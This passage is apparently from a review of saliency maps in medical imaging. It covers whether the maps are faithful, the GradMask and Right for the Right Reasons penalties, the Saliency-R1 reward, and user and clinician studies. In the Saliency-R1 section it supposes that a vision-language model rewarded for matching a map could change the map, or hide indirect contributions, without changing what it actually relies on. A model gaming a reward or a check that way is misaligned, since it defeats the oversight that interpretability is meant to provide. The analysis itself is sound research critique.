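Saliency maps sometimes overlap well with expert annotations. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game accuracy of 91% for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images. Results like these make the maps more useful for finding tumours, but they don't show that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

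### Plausible maps for wrong predictions

Hospitals often display a heatmap next to a prediction in the hope that a doctor will notice when the network relied on the wrong part of the image. This works only if maps for wrong predictions look worse than maps for correct ones. IoU with an annotated lesion can't test this for false positives, because a patient without the disease has no lesion to outline.

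Chapagai and colleagues therefore used the outline of the chest. They divided the relevance mass inside the chest by the fraction of the image it covers, so a uniform map scores 1. They then tested how well this score separated correct positive predictions from false positives at three sites: the hospital that supplied the training data, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. The table shows the AUCs for the convolutional network. The last column uses the network's confidence, measured by how far its output lay above the threshold for a positive prediction.

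| Site | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The saliency map was useless as a warning of errors at the first two sites and weaker than confidence at the third. Adding it to a confidence-based detector raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, and made the detector worse in Hanoi. More concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the training hospital, but the relationship was reversed in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this to the different mix of diseases at each site.

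The chest is a very large target, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive predictions had maps less concentrated on it than a uniform map. A finer test might have caught more errors. But there is also a structural reason to expect little from these maps. In this kind of network, the cells of the class activation map add up to the class score, apart from a constant:

Σ M(u, v) = H·W·(z − b),

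where M(u, v) is the map at position (u, v), H and W are the height and width of its grid, z is the class score and b is a fixed bias. Grad-CAM shows the positive part of this map. A confident false alarm has a high z, so it must come with strong evidence somewhere in the map, and for a chest disease that evidence will usually be in the chest.

Conversely, predictions can get worse while the saliency map stays the same. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that the AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps.

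### Penalising gradients outside the marks

Expert outlines can also serve as training data, for instance in Ross and colleagues' Right for the Right Reasons. With two classes, its penalty on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities has a simple form. Let z be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of the first class. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. The two add up to 1 − 2p, so the penalty for one example is

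λ · (1 − 2p)² · Σ (∂z/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the inputs marked as irrelevant.

The penalty in Right for the Right Reasons has a factor of (1 − 2p)², which is 0.96 when p = 0.99, so it still works on confident predictions. A penalty on the gradient of p would almost vanish there, because its factor is p²(1 − p)², or about 0.0001. But (1 − 2p)² is only 0.04 at p = 0.6 and zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty in Right for the Right Reasons is weakest on uncertain predictions, where a small change in an irrelevant input could change the prediction.

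Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, proposed a related penalty for scans with an outlined lesion. Let S be 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The basic version adds

‖(1 − S) · ∂ŷ₁/∂x‖₂

to the classification loss, where ŷ₁ is the network's output for the unhealthy class. The "contrast" version, which they used in their experiments, adds

‖(1 − S) · ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x‖₂,

where ŷ₀ is the output for the healthy class.

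If the outputs are logits, a network can avoid the basic penalty while still relying on features outside the lesion. Suppose ŷ₁ = a + 2b and ŷ₀ = 0, where a comes from the lesion and b from outside it. Subtracting 2b from both outputs gives ŷ₁ = a and ŷ₀ = −2b. The probabilities stay the same and the network still relies on b, but the basic penalty drops to zero. The contrast penalty remains, because the difference between the outputs is still a + 2b. Srinivas and Fleuret described this same freedom to shift logits.

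Simpson and colleagues trained networks on small sets of scans and averaged the test AUC over 20 random seeds:

| Scans | Training examples | AUC without GradMask | AUC with GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 128 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Pancreas tumour | 128 | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Heart | 64 | 0.864 | 0.877 |
| Brain tumour | 128 | 0.826 | 0.798 |

They concluded that GradMask reduces overfitting on small datasets. The three gains in the table support this less well than they might seem to. If the 20 runs are treated as independent, the published standard deviations place the gains for the pancreas and the heart within about 1.3 standard errors of zero. The liver gain is about 2.7 standard errors from zero and the loss on brain tumours about 3.9, so the loss is the clearest of the four results.

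Simpson and colleagues mention that some tasks were too hard for their network, perhaps because shrinking the images had degraded small tumours. The loss may also have occurred because a brain tumour can displace or swell the tissue around it, and a penalty on everything outside the outline would discourage the network from using those signs.

### When accuracy and overlap come apart

GradMask's test scores don't show whether the network improved because it relied more on the lesion. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy and overlap together. It started from the common assumption that a network that generalises well should have saliency maps that highlight the right anatomy, and used annotations to push networks toward such maps.

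Besides GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, they tested three methods that hide the area outside the marks by shuffling its pixels. The simplest, Masked, trains only on the shuffled pictures. ActDiff shows the network both versions and adds a penalty for the difference between its internal responses,

λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂,

where o is the output of a chosen layer before its activation function. The third, Adversarial, trains a second network to tell the two sets of responses apart and trains the classifier to prevent it.

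In the first test, networks had to tell whether an artificial picture contained one cross or two. In training, a small box sat in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right corner when there were two. The test pictures reversed this rule. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0, which means it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test pictures in the wrong order.

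Here accuracy and overlap went together, with one exception. ActDiff, Adversarial, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons all moved the maps away from the box and improved the test AUC, although training with the two gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance. The exception was masked training, which solved the task while its maps still highlighted the box. The network had never seen the box during training, so it could not have learned to use or ignore it.

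Viviano and colleagues then created similar shifts in real X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, and 90% of those in the test data came from another. For pneumonia, they did the same with two patient positions, front to back and back to front. The overlap in the table is the IoU between the plain gradient map and the annotation, averaged over ten training runs.

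| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but slightly reduced the overlap (IoU) with the expert annotation. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. On hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, while Masked had the highest AUC and slightly less overlap than ordinary training. The heart annotation was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so a high IoU there doesn't mean the map outlined the heart.

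GradMask's effect on agreement with the expert marks depended on the type of saliency map, which matters for gradient penalties in general. On the pneumonia data, GradMask raised the IoU of the plain gradient from 0.10 to 0.17, but the IoU of an occlusion map stayed at 0.08. GradMask apparently reduced the gradients outside the marks without making the network less sensitive to large changes there. On the heart data, the IoU of the occlusion map improved too, from 0.41 to 0.50.

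ActDiff's gain on pneumonia may not come from its penalty. In a wider search over settings, Viviano and colleagues found one with an even higher AUC, 0.71, in which the penalty's weight λ was about 10⁻¹². They suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights. I think it more likely that a penalty weighted this lightly had no effect and that something else in the training produced the improvement.

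One possible explanation is the learning rate, which was about 0.00002 in that run and 0.01 for the ordinary network. The search tried only 20 settings for each method, so it could have missed a good setting for ordinary training. Training an ordinary network at the lower rate would test this explanation.

The methods also relied on validation data that a developer might not have. In the main experiments, the validation images used to choose the settings had the same reversed pattern as the test images. Viviano and colleagues repeated the training with validation images that matched the training data and with every penalty weight set to 1. On pneumonia, ActDiff's AUC was 0.33, below the ordinary network's 0.37. On hearts, the gains from Masked, ActDiff and GradMask remained.

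The annotations gave almost no benefit when there was no shift. GradMask changed the AUC by only 0.01 in either direction, and ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63 on hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. A much smaller λ restored the AUC on hearts but not on pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose overfitting. They cautioned that their datasets were small and medical, that the shifts were large, and that their methods can't remove misleading cues inside the marks. They also noted that a convolutional network can learn a filter from the marked region that responds to similar patterns elsewhere, which may be why all of the networks still highlighted areas outside the marks.

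### Training for well-placed maps

Some training methods target the saliency map directly. The brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues used contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, which needs no tumour outlines. When a scan is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. The training loss is low when the altered scan's map resembles the original scan's map after the same change, and differs from the maps of other scans.

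The pointing-game result improved, as described earlier, and relevance mass rose from 11% to 18%. The removal tests gave conflicting results, both overall and within two of the three tumour types. For meningiomas, the score for restoring pixels worsened from 0.96 to 0.90, while the score for removing whole regions improved from 0.44 to 0.53. For gliomas, the pixel-restoration score improved from 0.81 to 0.92, while the region-removal score worsened from 0.42 to 0.39. The maps concentrated more on the tumours, but the tests did not consistently show that they ranked the evidence better.

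*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The saliency map adds up how much each part of the picture contributes directly to the model's output by way of the words in the reasoning, and drops negative contributions. Training samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is the sum of a score for a correct answer, a score for the right format and the relevance mass inside a box that a person drew around the region needed to answer the question.

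Training with the saliency reward raised a seven-billion-parameter model's pointing-game accuracy from 24.5% to 38.6% and its relevance mass from 19.3% to 30.1%. Similar training without the reward reached 32.6% and 25.3%, so the reward accounts for slightly less than half of each gain. It also improved the answers by an average of 1.5% across nine benchmarks. A model trained with the saliency reward alone was only 0.6% worse on average than the full version. This is surprising because the reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct, and it suggests that the annotations teach the model something useful about where to look.

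Gong and colleagues call reasoning faithful when its saliency map matches the annotation, which is localisation in the terms used here. They also ran removal tests on the map itself, and it did as well as or better than most alternatives, but they used an off-the-shelf model. A map that was accurate before training can become less accurate once training rewards the model for producing a particular map.

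The map counts only direct contributions. If an early layer copies information from a patch outside the box to the position of a patch inside it, and the answer then draws on that position, the map credits the patch inside. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that such indirect contributions are small, but the models in those studies were not rewarded for hiding them.

Adding noise to the picture tests what the model relies on without using the saliency map. One version of each picture gets noise inside the marked box, and another gets the same noise outside it. If training has shifted the model's reliance to the marked region, noise outside the box should do less harm than it did before training, while noise inside should still do a lot. If noise outside does as much harm as before, training has changed the saliency map more than what the model relies on. The amount of noise and the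 size of each region also affect the comparison, because the background usually covers more pixels than the box.

### Real evidence outside the marks

Akter and colleagues' dataset illustrates why a network might rely on regions outside the tumour. Their ordinary network identified pituitary tumours correctly 95% of the time, but its Grad-CAM map peaked inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown that tumour type can be predicted from other parts of the image, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so a slice through that area may itself be a strong clue.

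If the network uses this clue, an accurate map should highlight the surrounding anatomy. Like a map that highlights the grey square in Decoy MNIST, it will score badly on localisation, because the annotation marks only where the tumour is and not everything in the image that helps to identify it.

The annotation also doesn't separate good evidence outside the marked area from bad. Swelling around a tumour and a hospital's label in the corner of the scan both lie outside the outline, so they lower the overlap by the same amount if the map highlights them equally. GradMask penalises both, although only the swelling is likely to still be useful at another hospital.

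Replacing the area outside the expert's outline and measuring the change in the output shows whether the network uses that area. Testing the network on scans where the suspected clue no longer accompanies the disease shows whether that use is safe. The outline alone cannot answer either question, but it still helps in choosing what to test if the saliency map is reasonably faithful for that network, because a bright patch far from any lesion is an obvious place to start.

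Good overlap needs the same checks. If one hospital's scanner makes the whole image slightly brighter, a network could recognise the hospital from the lesion's pixels. Its saliency map could then fall entirely inside the expert's outline even though the network was using a shortcut.

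## Studies of people who read the maps

People read saliency maps to decide whether to rely on a network. A cleaner map helps them if it lets them predict what the network will do or notice that the network is using the wrong evidence. Many researchers have instead asked people whether they trust or understand a map, but people can say yes to either question about a map that does not help them judge the network.

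### Ratings of cleaner maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year of experience in computer vision, plain gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each picture, the students saw maps from three networks, in random order and without knowing which network was which. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they compared the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

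| Network | Enough information | Trust | Picked as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, with internal smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students did not have to predict the networks' outputs or find their mistakes, so the ratings can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The two networks they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures from these datasets. Those networks withstood attacks much better, but students could not tell either of these things from a heatmap.

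Smoothing itself hardly changed trust, which rose from 3.08 to 3.14. Bhusal and colleagues report tiny p-values for every comparison, some below 10⁻³⁸. Their signed-rank test can't produce values that small from 65 pairs, so they must have counted repeated ratings by the same student as independent. Treating them as independent makes the small difference in trust look more certain than it is.

The students' comments suggest that they were judging by eye how well the maps localised the object. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object better. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports that people's judgements of whether a map aligns with an object depend partly on the design of the visualisation.

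Experts also reported more trust after seeing a Grad-CAM map in 86.7% of the evaluations in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*. The paper treats this as a sign of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

### Predicting the network's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answer and a saliency map, then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Each person saw only one kind of map, and about 30 people saw each kind in each task.

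The first network distinguished huskies from wolves, largely by the background. The second identified two families of leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. In the husky and fox tasks, the network misclassified half of the pictures, so people who always predicted the correct animal would score only 50%. The table gives the published accuracy of people's predictions, averaged over the three tests, in percent.

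| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| A map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

This is the closest available test of whether cleaning a map helps its readers, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps describe the same network. SmoothGrad looked better for huskies and wolves, made no difference for leaves and may have been worse for foxes. The advantage for huskies and wolves isn't firm. SmoothGrad's 12.4-point lead over no map was only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.034), so its 8.4-point lead over the plain gradient probably would not have been.

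Colin and colleagues suggest that the right amount of smoothing depends on the evidence the network uses. A plain gradient map breaks a large background of snow or grass into many small patches, so the reader can't tell whether the network uses the whole area or some combination of details. The leaf network seemed to rely on fine details such as veins and edges, so smoothing had less to repair and Grad-CAM's maps may have been too coarse. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network doesn't know in advance which case applies.

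No map helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the map highlights the ear in both species, the reader still doesn't know whether the network responds to its shape, size or colour, and cleaning the map wouldn't supply that information.

They also compared the usefulness of each map with its score on removal tests. Better scores did not predict better understanding, and some of the least useful maps scored among the best. Since those tests are unreliable, this doesn't mean that faithfulness is useless to readers. Simpler maps, measured by how small they become when compressed, tended to be more useful for the huskies and wolves, but there was no clear relationship for the leaves.

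SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differ from plain gradient maps in more than smoothness or sparsity. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only smoothness or sparsity in one network's maps and then measured how well people understood the network. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of user studies of saliency maps, gives little reason to expect a large effect, because it found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results while the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

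### Finding a network that relies on the wrong evidence

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a network that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, the network's predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

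| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the background network's maps did not highlight what they expected. Some still recommended the network, and the ratings varied widely. Testers rejected the network trained with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were bad. For both the normal and background networks, the median ratings were the same with SmoothGrad as with the plain gradient, so smoothing brought no visible benefit.

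The maps had performed well when Adebayo and colleagues tested them without readers. They trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo, and it classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps both scored 0.83 for similarity to a reference map of the background, where 1 is a perfect match. Readers can therefore be unsure about a network even when its maps highlight the problem.

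The researchers in that experiment knew what to look for, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested users who might not, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They gave 200 people SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or predictions alone, and warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The median recommendation for a network that relied on such a signal was 4 out of 5 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad, with or without a warning.

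SmoothGrad thus moved people from recommending the network to being undecided. The paper marks this result as statistically significant only for people without a warning, which is odd because knowing what to look for should make a map more useful. The only group that rejected the network had a warning and used concept activation, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a hospital tag.

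Adebayo and colleagues also measured, without involving readers, how much the maps reveal. They pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray from one age group and trained a network to predict age. They counted a network as reliant on the tag if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of predictions to that age group, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. In another version, they used a blurred background instead of the tag. The table gives structural similarity, where 1 means identical images.

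| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and tag, reliant network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Map and tag, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of the two networks, X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Map and blurred area, reliant network | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Averaging over noise barely changed any of these values. Guided Backpropagation, which uses masking, gave the closest match to the tag when the network relied on the tag, but also when the network was normal. On X-rays without a tag, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the two networks looked much alike, so a user who inspected only those X-rays would see little cause for concern. None of the methods did well with the blurred background.

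The second row may not be the false alarm it appears to be, because the normal network may still respond slightly to the tag, as the BlockMNIST networks apparently did to the meaningless square. The low values for the other three methods in the third row may not be a useful warning to readers, because noise and different random starts also lower structural similarity.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. Its evidence is a score for comparing explanation methods, which doesn't show whether a person reading the maps would notice the signal.

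### Doctors and biased networks

It matters most in medicine whether a warning sign in a map changes a decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions, and the other 231 did not.

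Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval includes both no benefit and a recovery of more than half the loss.

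The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap made the bias visible by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The trial compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether a cleaner or noisier version would have worked better.

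Maps may also add little when the AI's predictions are useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. Practice or a further look at the scans could explain part of that increase, because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order.

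### Two ways of being misled

A map can mislead its reader by omitting a feature the network uses. Suppose a network scores pneumonia by adding evidence from the lungs to evidence of old age in the bones. If cleaning removes the bones from the map, the network appears to use only the lungs, and even a careful reader can't discover the bias from it. A more faithful map would show the bones as well, so the reader could discover the bias.

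A reader can also mistake a faithful map for proof that the network is right. Suppose another network uses only the lungs but classifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia. Its map correctly highlights the lungs, but the diagnosis is wrong. Making the map more faithful can't help here, because the network used the right part of the picture and still misclassified it. In Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, the network's confidence was a better guide to such errors than how well the map concentrated on the chest.

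In the clinician trial, some clinicians followed the biased model's prediction even though its map showed that it was using the wrong evidence. They may have taken any highlighted area as support for the diagnosis, failed to recognise the signs of age, or paid little attention to the map. The diagnoses that Jabbour and colleagues measured can't distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment could separate the two problems by showing one group plain maps and another group cleaned maps from the same biased network. Both groups would first predict the network's answer for an 80-year-old with clear lungs, then judge whether one of its diagnoses was correct. If cleaning hides the bias, the group with cleaned maps should make worse predictions. If both groups predict the network's answers well but still accept its wrong diagnoses, better maps won't prevent that mistake.
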